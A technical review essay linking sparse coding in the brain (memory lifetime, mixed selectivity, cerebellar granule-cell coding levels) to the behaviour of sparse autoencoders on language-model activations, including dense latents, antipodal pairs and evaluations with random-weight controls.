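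Auer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime*, worked out how long a memory survives in such a network. Each connection is either on or off. The network sees every pair of patterns once and switches on each relevant silent connection with probability $\eta$, the strength of plasticity. It then switches off other connections so that a constant fraction $c$ stays on. Right after learning, the relevant connections are more likely to be on than the rest. If every input neuron could in principle connect to every output neuron, this excess after $P$ further memories is about

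$$(1-c)\,\eta\; e^{-\eta f_{\text{in}} f_{\text{out}} P/c}$$

where $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ are the coding levels of the inputs and outputs. The memory's lifetime is the value of $P$ at which the excess becomes too small for recall. It grows as $1/(\eta f_{\text{in}} f_{\text{out}})$, times a logarithmic factor, so halving both coding levels makes an old memory fade a quarter as fast.

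Inputs can also be too sparse. An output neuron recognises its pattern by receiving more input than the other output neurons. This surplus grows in proportion to the number of active inputs, while random fluctuations grow only with its square root. With too few active inputs, the fluctuations exceed the surplus from the start. In simulations with 1,000 input and 1,000 output neurons, all at a coding level of 2.5%, recall failed immediately when $\eta$ was below about 0.25, and lifetime was longest at $\eta = 0.6$. At a coding level of 10%, the best $\eta$ was only 0.2. A sparse memory can therefore make larger changes to its connections, which Auer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some brain regions learn faster than others.

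The best number of active inputs stayed the same as the input layer grew, so the best fraction of active inputs was smaller in larger networks. This makes it hard to name one ideal fraction for memory, even within a single model.

Sparse patterns also hold less information. Among 1,000 neurons, a choice of 10 active ones carries about 78 bits, and a choice of 500 carries about 995. The denser pattern holds about 13 times as much information but involves 2,500 times as many connections, so sparse storage is still more efficient. But Dupret, Fusi and Panzeri (2025) point out in *Neural population activity for memory* that the reduction in interference depends on spreading the active neurons evenly across memories. A neuron that is active in every memory causes interference in all of them, even if few other neurons are active.

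### Telling things apart and treating them alike

Energy use and storage capacity are poor measures of how well a code guides an animal's actions. An animal has to discriminate between a poisonous berry and a similar edible one, which is easier if the two berries produce different patterns of neural activity. It also has to generalize, so that it recognises the edible berry in a different light, and this is easier if the berry produces similar patterns in both lights. In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi showed that the sparseness of neurons that respond to combinations of inputs controls the trade-off between discrimination and generalization.

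Parnas, Manoim and Lin (2024), in *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, explain why the fruit fly doesn't use a single Kenyon cell for each odour. Such a code could represent only about 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours also helps the fly treat similar mixtures of chemicals as the same smell. But fly larvae also need to tell similar odours apart. They do so if they met both odours in training and only one came with a reward. If they met only one odour in training, they generalize from it to the other.

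Neurons that respond to combinations of features have mixed selectivity. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues described it in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). Suppose an animal sees squares and triangles that are either red or blue. In a pure code, one neuron responds to squares, one to triangles, one to red and one to blue, so each object activates two neurons. In a fully mixed code, one neuron responds to red squares, another to blue squares and so on, so each object activates one neuron.

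Suppose only red squares and blue triangles are edible. With the mixed code, a downstream neuron can identify them by adding up the two relevant cells. With the pure code, no weighted sum can separate edible shapes from inedible ones. The weights of "red" and "square" would have to add up to more than some threshold, as would those of "blue" and "triangle". The weights of the inedible pairs, "red" and "triangle" and "blue" and "square", would each have to add up to less. This is impossible because the edible pairs and the inedible pairs contain the same four weights, so their totals are equal, but one total would have to be more than twice the threshold and the other less.

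Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, showed that mixing also protects against noise. They considered objects with $K$ features, such as colour and shape, and codes in which each neuron responds to a particular combination of $O$ of them. Taking the squared firing rates as the energy cost, they found

$$\frac{(\text{smallest distance between two response patterns})^2}{\text{energy}} = \frac{2O}{K}$$

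With two features, a fully mixed code has twice the squared distance of a pure code for the same energy. But it needs more neurons: a million for six features with ten possible values each, compared with 60 for the pure code.

Mixing also makes generalization harder. Suppose a readout is trained to tell red from blue using only squares. It will also work for triangles in the pure code, because the same two colour neurons respond, but it will fail in the mixed code, because triangles activate neurons it was not trained on. Wójcik and colleagues used this contrast to interpret the change in prefrontal cortex described earlier. In their models, random mixing makes stimuli easy to discriminate but limits generalization, while a code restricted to what the task requires generalizes easily but limits discrimination.

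The mixed code in this example is sparser than the pure one, but its advantages come from the number of dimensions its response patterns occupy, not from sparseness. Johnston and colleagues note that rotating the whole set of patterns can make almost every neuron respond to every object without changing the distances between patterns. The rotated code therefore keeps these advantages, although it may be harder for a brain to build.

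### A model in which the task sets the coding level

In *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023) asked which coding level (the fraction of neurons active at once) suits which task, and whether the answer could explain why cerebellar granule cells are densely active while Kenyon cells are sparsely active. Both kinds of cell form an expansion layer, in which a small number of inputs connects to a much larger number of neurons. In a cat, about 7,000 input fibres feed the roughly 200,000 granule cells that connect to a single Purkinje cell.

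In the model, a vector $x$ holds a few task variables, such as the angles and speeds of an arm's joints. The expansion layer computes

$$h = \max(Jx - \theta,\, 0)$$

where $J$ is a matrix of random weights and $\theta$ is a threshold that all the neurons share. Raising $\theta$ silences more neurons and so lowers the coding level $f$. A readout neuron, standing in for the Purkinje cell, computes a weighted sum of $h$. Its weights are the only thing that learns, and least-squares regression finds the best ones for a set of training examples.

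Xie and colleagues tested this network on two families of tasks. In the first, random categorization, the network learned to sort random patterns into two arbitrary classes, and they tested it on slightly noisy copies of the same patterns. Their main example used 1,000 patterns with 50 coordinates each. In the second, the network learned a continuous function of three variables from 30 examples, and they tested it on new points. A length scale set how slowly the function changed.

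Performance on random categorization was always best at a coding level below 0.1, whatever the number of patterns, the noise or the number of coordinates. For continuous functions, the best coding level depended on the length scale, and slowly varying functions were easiest to learn with much denser codes. The difference was largest when there were few training examples.

The explanation starts from the overlap between the responses to two inputs $x$ and $x'$, which mathematicians call the kernel:

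$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{M}\, h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons in the expansion layer. The kernel determines how far a lesson learned at one input carries over to another. A simple way to see its dependence on the coding level is to ask what share of the neurons active for one input are also active for the other. For a very large layer with normally distributed random weights and inputs of unit length, the shares are:

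| Coding level | Nearly identical inputs (cosine similarity 0.9) | Similar inputs (0.5) | Unrelated inputs (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 69% | 32% | 10% |
| 1% | 54% | 13% | 1% |

In random categorization, only the two ends of this scale matter, because different patterns are nearly unrelated and a test pattern is almost identical to one training pattern. A sparse code removes nearly all the overlap between unrelated patterns and keeps much of the overlap between a pattern and its noisy copy. When the task is to learn a smooth function from 30 examples, the middle of the scale matters too. The network has to combine evidence from examples at many distances from the test point, but a very sparse code makes most of these examples irrelevant to one another.

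To make this precise, Xie and colleagues split both the kernel and the target function $g$ into waves of different frequencies $\psi_\alpha$:

$$K(x,x') = \sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha\, \psi_\alpha(x)\,\psi_\alpha(x'), \qquad g(x) = \sum_\alpha c_\alpha\, \psi_\alpha(x)$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_\alpha$ is the kernel's weight on one wave, and $c_\alpha$ is the amount of that wave in the function to be learned. The expected error on new inputs is

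$$\text{Error} = C_1 \sum_\alpha \left(\frac{c_\alpha}{C_2 + \lambda_\alpha}\right)^2$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same for all waves. Waves with large eigenvalues add little to the error, so a network learns a function well if its large eigenvalues fall on the waves that the function contains.

A simplified version with inputs on a circle shows how much the coding level matters. The neurons' preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle, and their weights all have the same length. At a coding level of 50%, the eigenvalue for a wave with four cycles around the circle is 0.7% of that for a wave with one cycle. At a coding level of 10%, it is 74%. With the dense code, slow waves can therefore be learned from few examples but fast ones are hardly learned at all, while with the sparse code the two are learned almost alike. A smooth function consists mainly of slow waves, so it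 suits the dense code. Arbitrary labels can change abruptly from one pattern to the next, so the errors in random categorization come mostly from fast waves, which are easier to learn with the sparse code.

Models of specific tasks mostly fit this picture. A network that predicts the position of a two-jointed arm 0.2 seconds ahead did best with a much denser code than random categorization requires. A model of odour learning in the fly did best with a coding level below 0.1, in line with recordings from Kenyon cells. Weakly electric fish learn to cancel the signals that their own electric pulses produce. In a detailed model of this circuit, performance levelled off at around the coding level that the biological data imply. A model of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns was less informative because it worked well at a wide range of coding levels.

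These results show that dense granule-cell activity is compatible with the idea that the cerebellum recodes its inputs, but not that the coding level evolved for this reason. As the theory predicts, weakening the inhibition of Kenyon cells impairs odour discrimination in flies, and weakening the inhibition of granule cells impairs a learned eye-blink response in mice. The theory also predicts that making granule-cell activity sparser would impair smooth movement. The experiments that Xie and colleagues cite make activity denser, and older theories already predicted that denser codes are worse, so testing the effect of sparser activity would be more informative.

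### What carries over to artificial networks

The energy argument does not apply to a standard transformer. Its matrix multiplications take the same time and power whether a unit's value is zero or not, unless special software or hardware skips the zeros. In the residual stream, hardly any coordinate is exactly zero. The L1 penalty of an SAE resembles a penalty on energy use, but researchers add it after the language model has finished training, so it has no effect on how the model is trained.

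The memory argument applies only partly to language models. The lifetime formula describes a network that has on-or-off connections and is shown each memory once, whereas a language model adjusts continuous weights over a very large number of training steps. The general point about interference still applies, because superposition relies on it too, but superposition requires the features to be sparse, not the neurons.

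The task argument is the most promising one for language models, because its mathematics comes from the theory of artificial networks. Parnas and colleagues point out that the expansion layer corresponds to what machine-learning researchers call a hidden layer. Each layer of a transformer contains a similar circuit, which expands the residual stream, applies a non-linear function and reads out the result with a matrix. A language model might therefore use dense codes for quantities that vary smoothly, such as position in a text, and sparse codes for arbitrary facts, such as who wrote which book. This is only a conjecture, because the weights into the expansion layer are random and fixed in the model of Xie and colleagues, while a transformer learns these weights and can shape its code in ways that the theory doesn't cover.

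In all these arguments, sparseness also means that few neurons are active, whereas in an SAE it means that few directions are active. The kernel consists of dot products, which don't change when $h$ is rotated, so a rotated sparse code could have every neuron active and still have the same eigenvalues and the same error. The coding level matters in the model only because the threshold changes the geometry of the responses, so the best coding level for a task doesn't directly give the number of dictionary entries needed for a short description of the activity.

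In the circle example, the wave with one cycle corresponds to two directions in the space of neural activity, one for the cosine of the input's angle and one for the sine. These two directions carry 84% of the variance at a coding level of 50%, compared with 18% at a coding level of 10%. Both are dense, because the sine and cosine of an angle are close to zero for only a few inputs. An SAE could cover them with two antipodal pairs.

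## What a sparsity objective does to a dense variable

An SAE can describe a single dense variable well by keeping one latent active on nearly every token. Many dense variables together need more active latents than the sparsity objective allows, so the SAE has to drop some of them or describe them using other variables. Those other variables can look more meaningful to a person than the ones the model really uses.

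### One variable on every token

Suppose a language model stores a number $s$, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, along a unit direction $d$ at every token. The SAE can cover both signs with an antipodal pair of latents, exactly one of which is active on each token where $s$ is nonzero. The pair therefore adds 1 to L0. Ten such variables add 10, which leaves an SAE with an L0 of 32 only 22 active latents for everything else about the token. This may also harm the sparse part of the description, since Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs with too low an L0 learn mixtures of correlated features.

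The SAE could also represent the variable with a single latent. If $s$ never falls below $-1$, the decoder bias can supply $-d$ on every token, and one latent with the value $s + 1$ can supply the rest. This uses one fewer dictionary entry, but the latent is still active on almost every token. It also raises the L1 penalty. If $s$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the penalty averages $\lambda$ for the single latent and $\lambda/2$ for the pair.

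Another option is to allow negative latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes keeping the $k$ latents with the largest absolute values, so that one dictionary entry can cover both ends of a scale such as male and female. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this change lowered the reconstruction error by about 30 to 40% on synthetic data but raised it on activations from a real language model and a real vision model. This increase contradicts earlier work on AbsTopK, possibly because the training procedures differed. Signed latents reduce only the number of dictionary entries needed, and the variable still takes up one active latent per token.

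Using a latent for a dense variable can be worthwhile. Leaving out the variable's value $s$ adds $s^2$ to the squared error, so if the variable has a large variance, including it reduces the error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds on most tokens. Problems arise when there are many dense variables of similar size.

### Fifty variables at once

If a model stores 50 independent standard normal variables $x_1, \dots, x_{50}$ along perpendicular directions, an SAE can represent each with an antipodal pair of latents. Omitting $x_i$ adds $x_i^2$ to the squared reconstruction error, so the best reconstruction with ten active latents keeps the ten variables with the largest absolute values.

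Ten out of 50 is a fifth, and a standard normal variable lies further than $t = 1.28$ from zero a fifth of the time. Keeping the ten largest is therefore roughly the same as keeping every variable beyond this threshold. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the share of the variance that survives is

$$2\int_t^\infty x^2 \varphi(x)\,dx = 2t\,\varphi(t) + P(|x| > t)$$

which follows from integration by parts, because $\varphi'(x) = -x\varphi(x)$. For $t = 1.28$ this gives $0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65$. With 25 active latents, the threshold is 0.674 and the share is $0.43 + 0.50 = 0.93$.

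| Dense variables | Active latents | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 44% |
| 50 | 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 25 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |

An SAE that captures 65% of the variance still represents each variable as zero on 80% of tokens, including tokens where the true value is 1 or $-1$. Each latent is active on only 10% of tokens, the usual threshold for calling a latent dense, so a researcher inspecting the dictionary could easily mistake these for ordinary sparse latents.

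A larger dictionary can do better by adding directions that combine several variables. In 50 dimensions, the best of 16,000 random directions typically accounts for about 27% of a random vector's squared length, while the best single axis accounts for about 12%. But the gain from further directions is small. In a control experiment by Gao and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, error on purely Gaussian data scaled as dictionary size to the power of about $-0.04$, compared with $-0.26$ for activations from GPT-2 small. Doubling the dictionary therefore removes at most about 3% of the error on the Gaussian data and 16% on the GPT-2 activations.

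Real activations are easier to encode sparsely because they are not spread evenly in all directions. Some combinations of values occur often, and one latent that points at a common combination can replace many others.

### Giraffes or furriness

A thought experiment from the debate over SAEs shows why this saving might mislead. In it, a 60-layer transformer draws animals. The first 30 layers convert a request such as "draw me a giraffe" into 50 numbers for furriness, size, tail length and so on. The last 30 layers draw whatever the numbers describe and contain nothing specific to giraffes. If someone set the numbers to describe a unicorn, these layers would draw one, even if no unicorn had appeared in training.

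An SAE trained on the last 30 layers while the network draws thousands of different animals could describe a giraffe exactly with 50 active attribute latents, or with one latent that points at the giraffe's combination of attributes. The single latent is sparser and also has a lower L1 penalty. If all 50 attributes have the same absolute value, the penalty for the attribute description is $\sqrt{50}$, or about seven, times as large. The SAE would therefore probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". These latents would be easy to interpret, and they would be accurate in that the activations do contain enough information to tell which animal the network is drawing. But they would be a poor guide to how the drawing layers work, because a circuit that reads only the animal's size would appear to have a small connection to every animal in the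 dictionary.

The main reply is that a language model, unlike the drawing network, can do a huge number of tasks and does roughly one at a time. It might use one dense code for the animal it is describing, another for the grammar of a Latin sentence and another for a piece of Rust code, but it rarely needs these codes together. Each variable is then sparse over all the text, even if it is dense within its own task. The SAE's limited dictionary also favours latents for attributes over latents for species, because covering animals with 50 attribute latents that fire together leaves more room for other tasks than covering them with 1,000 latents for individual species. On this account, an SAE with a large dictionary and only one task would still behave as the thought experiment describes.

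If the critics are right, enlarging the dictionary should produce latents for ever narrower kinds of animal and few for attributes. If the reply is right, the dictionary should contain blocks of latents that activate together only on text about animals, with each latent's value varying from animal to animal.

The budget calculation partly supports the reply. If animals come up on 1% of tokens and need 50 active latents there, they add only 0.5 to the average L0. A design that limits only the average can allow this, but a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ can't, because it has 32 active latents on every token. The reply also doesn't cover variables that matter in every task, such as position in the text, which always use part of the budget. The argument from limited room also weakens as dictionaries grow to tens of millions of latents.

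### Reasoning and the word "wait"

The sparsity objective could also affect how researchers find latents for complex behaviour. They often compare two sets of texts, such as step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web pages, and pick the latents whose activity differs most. But reasoning texts also share superficial habits, such as frequent use of the word "wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a sparsity objective tends to keep such a cue and lose the reasoning.

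Their model of an activation during reasoning has a fixed part for the cue and a variable part for everything that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a\,v_0 + \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i v_i$$

The directions $v_0, \dots, v_n$ are perpendicular and have unit length, and the $x_i$ are independent standard normal variables. The cue has strength $a$, and the variable part has average squared length $b^2$, however many dimensions it has. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, and its code $z$ minimises the squared error plus $\lambda \sum_i |z_i|$.

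Because the directions are perpendicular, each coordinate can be treated separately. The best code moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue therefore keeps the value $a - \lambda/2$ regardless of $n$. The other coordinates have a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, so as $n$ grows, more and more of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and vanish. The theorem bounds what is left:

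$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i^2 \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the code shrinks the cue to 0.8, retaining 64% of its squared length. It retains about 6% of the variable part's squared length if that part has 50 dimensions, and less than 0.001% if it has 500.

This result depends heavily on holding $b$ fixed, so each dimension has less variance as $n$ grows. If every $x_i$ kept its full size, the L1 penalty would treat each one as it would treat a single variable. The result also depends on the normal distribution, which rules out recurring combinations that a "giraffe" latent could represent. Finally, the theorem describes the best possible code for a given dictionary, while a real SAE must learn its dictionary and uses a much simpler encoder.

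Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. With $K$ active latents, it can capture at most $\frac{K}{n}\left(2\ln(2n) + 2\right)$ of the variable part. For ten active latents and 1,000 dimensions, this bound is 17%, about twice the true share of 8%. For ten active latents and 50 dimensions, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative, although the direct calculation shows a loss of 35%.

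The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, using open models from the Gemma and Llama families. Each tested the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each latent, a few of the tokens most associated with it were inserted into the web text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination and counting small effects. In the 14 combinations with the newest models, the effect was large for between 23% and 66% of the latents.

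For 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each might be detecting and wrote texts to refute the idea that it detected reasoning. Some texts activated the latent but contained no reasoning, while others paraphrased reasoning that had activated it and got almost no response. None of the 248 latents passed as a reasoning detector. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

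The test is very strict, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions and a single latent had to withstand all of them. The paper acknowledges that a group of latents might track reasoning together. The experiments also don't measure the variable part of the activations, so they don't show that sparsity removed it. They show that a latent can separate reasoning from other text very well without representing reasoning.

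### Different designs find different things

What an SAE misses depends on its type as well as on the model. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every encoder builds in assumptions about concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active only when it is among the $k$ largest. This gives it a more flexible boundary, but the SAE uses the same number of latents for every concept, however many dimensions the concept has.

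They tested the second point on artificial 128-dimensional data. Five clusters of points, each representing a concept, had similar total variance but varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80% for nearly all clusters at most settings.

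The TopK result is worse than expected from the budget calculation. With 50 Gaussian variables and a perfect dictionary, 16 active latents are enough to explain 80% of the variance. The trained SAEs needed about three times as many relative to the dimension, perhaps because they had to share one dictionary among five clusters, or because their encoders chose the wrong latents. The estimate that ten latents out of 50 explain 65% of the variance is therefore probably optimistic for a real SAE.

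In a simpler test with clusters in a plane, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents classified every point correctly for a cluster far from the centre, giving an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 1. Their F1 score never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster near the centre that no straight line could separate from the others.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. Its encoder measures how far an activation lies from a set of learned landmarks, and it can use any number of latents. It identified both clusters in the plane perfectly. But the concepts in these tests are all mutually exclusive, like giraffes and elephants, whereas furriness and size can occur in any combination. A landmark in the space of animals is a typical animal, so SpaDE would probably be even more likely than other SAEs to represent giraffes instead of size and furriness.

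The theory gives good reason to think that no single design suits every kind of concept. It is less clear how much this matters in large language models, because the experiments used artificial clusters, a small transformer trained on an invented grammar, and a vision model with ten classes of images.

### Learned by the model or present in the text

If an SAE can learn a latent for giraffes from a network that never uses the concept, its latents may reflect patterns in the data more than anything the network has learned. One way to check is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

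To score a latent, a language model described it from examples, then used the description to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other examples had activated the latent. In the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. A control that replaced every token with fresh random noise scored close to chance, so the test was not too easy.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because text is already sparse. Most words are rare, and each token enters the network as its own vector. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which is a sum of the same number of directions. Heap and colleagues show in toy examples that random layers may even make data look sparser.

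The latents did differ in what activated them, but the description scores did not reflect this. Most latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent something more abstract.

Some earlier results seem to conflict with those of Heap and colleagues. In an informal experiment, researchers trained SAEs on the feed-forward layers of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model before and after randomising its weights. With random weights, the best latents responded to single tokens, and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. Dense latents can therefore appear even where a model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer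 transformer from a random one. Model size can explain much of the conflict, because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew.

SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily sparse in the record of a game. If so, a random network would have no sparse pattern in its input to pass on.

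A different kind of check keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. The data combined 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time, and each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of these, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200. It keeps the largest latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

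With more realistic data, in which some directions were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. These data contained no dense variables, so an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong dictionary even when its sparsity assumption holds. The bias toward common directions should at least help it find a single dense variable.

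Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In some SAEs they froze the dictionary directions at random values. In others they let each direction move, but only as far as a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point. These "soft-frozen" SAEs came close to fully trained ones on several measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
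| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Despite their name, the soft-frozen directions can still learn a lot, so they are not simply random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. That is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random vectors are almost perpendicular. SAEs with completely frozen directions did clearly worse on some measures, explaining only 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. But they predicted a concept from one latent as well as fully trained SAEs did, so that measure is weak evidence of whether the directions are right. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match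 almost any concept by chance.

High scores on these benchmarks therefore don't show whether a model uses "giraffe" or "furriness". Tests on a known mechanism are more informative. Shi and colleagues describe one based on the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify the recipient in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In this test, SAEs with frozen random directions controlled the model's answer much less effectively than trained SAEs did.

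## Dense latents found in language models

Most trained SAEs contain some dense latents, which researchers at first suspected were training artifacts. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B have since shown that the latents track real directions in the model's activations. The model uses at least one of these directions to control how confident its predictions are, but more than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

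### A suspected fault of training

Gao and colleagues trained several SAEs in different ways on the same layer of GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens, and found that the same latents recurred among the densest. The two densest tracked position. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger towards the end of a text, and the other was active on about 35% and grew stronger towards the beginning. A third latent, active on about 30% of tokens, had a value close to 14.7 on the first token of each text and much smaller values elsewhere that followed no visible pattern. Another, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as lists of dates or records of chess games.

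The first-token latent and the repetition latent were each always paired with a latent pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. In each pair, the activity of the less dense latent seemed meaningless. Gao and colleagues conjectured that these pairs were "symptoms of optimization failure". On this view, the denser latent sometimes activates by mistake, and the SAE activates the other one to cancel it.

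The usual sparsity objectives do little to prevent dense latents. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that a penalty on L0 controls only the average density. Because L0 is the sum of all the densities $p_i$, one latent at 50% costs as much as fifty latents at 1%. They tried a penalty that grows faster for dense latents, which can be written as

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

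With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $3\lambda$ for the single latent at 50% and $0.55\lambda$ in total for the fifty rare ones. On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, this kind of penalty removed most latents above 10% density and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. But Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing them was desirable. The dense latents might have represented something real, and the SAE might have split each of them into several rarer latents that were just as hard to interpret.

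### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then zeroed out the part of every activation in this subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, the new SAE should have learned some too.

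When Sun and colleagues removed the dense latents' subspace and retrained the SAE, very few dense latents appeared, whether the SAE had 16,384 latents or 32,768. As a control, they instead removed the subspace of an equally large set of non-dense latents, and the retrained SAE had many more dense latents. Longer training did not remove dense latents. Their number stopped changing within about the first 100,000 steps.

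An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. This is expected if the subspace is a property of the language model and the choice of directions within it is partly arbitrary.

The ablation result rules out that training produces dense latents regardless of the data, but it does not show that the model has learned anything useful in the dense subspace. In the informal experiment on a Pythia model described earlier, many latents were dense even when the model's weights were random, and removing their subspace might well have eliminated them too. Other experiments are needed to show that the model uses a dense direction.

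### Two latents for one line

To measure how common antipodal pairs are, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j\right)\cdot\cos\!\left(d_i, d_j\right)$$

where $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and $d_i$ is its direction in the dictionary. If another latent is opposite in both respects, both cosines are near $-1$ and the score is near 1. Two almost identical latents would also score near 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates.

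The score rose with density. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 small and in Gemma-2-2B.

Such pairs are expected if the SAE is representing dense directions. They could also fit the conjecture of Gao and colleagues, but one latent can cancel another only if both are active on the same token, whereas the two sides of a line never occur together. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that most dense latents have an opposite that is never active at the same time. This is strong evidence against cancellation as a general explanation, though cancellation may still explain some pairs in GPT-2 small.

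### Six classes

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent using Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs that covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They identified six classes of dense latents and wrote an automatic test for each.

| Class | Test | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position mostly before layer 10, text position in all layers |
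| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether the latent is active (AUC above 0.75) | Early layers |
| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go in the intended direction | Middle layers |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with PC1 | Usually one antipodal pair per layer |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions that affect the output least | Last layers |
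| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character | Dense only in the last layer |

(AUC measures how well one quantity predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.)

The position latents that track paragraphs seem to respond to more than line breaks. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra line breaks for formatting, one of these latents kept tracking the real paragraphs. A pair of meaningful-word latents in layer 2 divides tokens between them. One is active on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other is active on proper nouns and words such as "the" and "in".

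Alphabet latents concern the next token, not the current one. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Of the 114 alphabet latents in the last layer, 21 are dense. The others are often more specific, such as one for words starting with "br" that is active on only 0.6% of tokens.

The principal-component latents are the least understood, because nobody has worked out what their activity means. Changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size neither removed them nor produced many more. Delisle and Tan also found two latents closely aligned with PC1 in every SAE they trained on Gemma-2-2B. They found none in five of the ten models they studied, so this class may not be universal.

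A latent can pass one of these tests even if it mixes several of the model's variables. Suppose a model stores position and some unrelated variable along two perpendicular directions, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An SAE could represent them just as accurately, and with the same number of active latents, along two directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each rotated direction would have a rank correlation of about 0.69 with position and would count as a position latent, although half of its variance would come from the other variable. For normally distributed quantities, a latent can meet the cut-off of 0.4 even if position accounts for only about 17% of its variance. Sun and colleagues list this kind of mixing as a limitation of their work, and found that latents that correlate with distance from a full stop also tend to correlate with distance from a line break.

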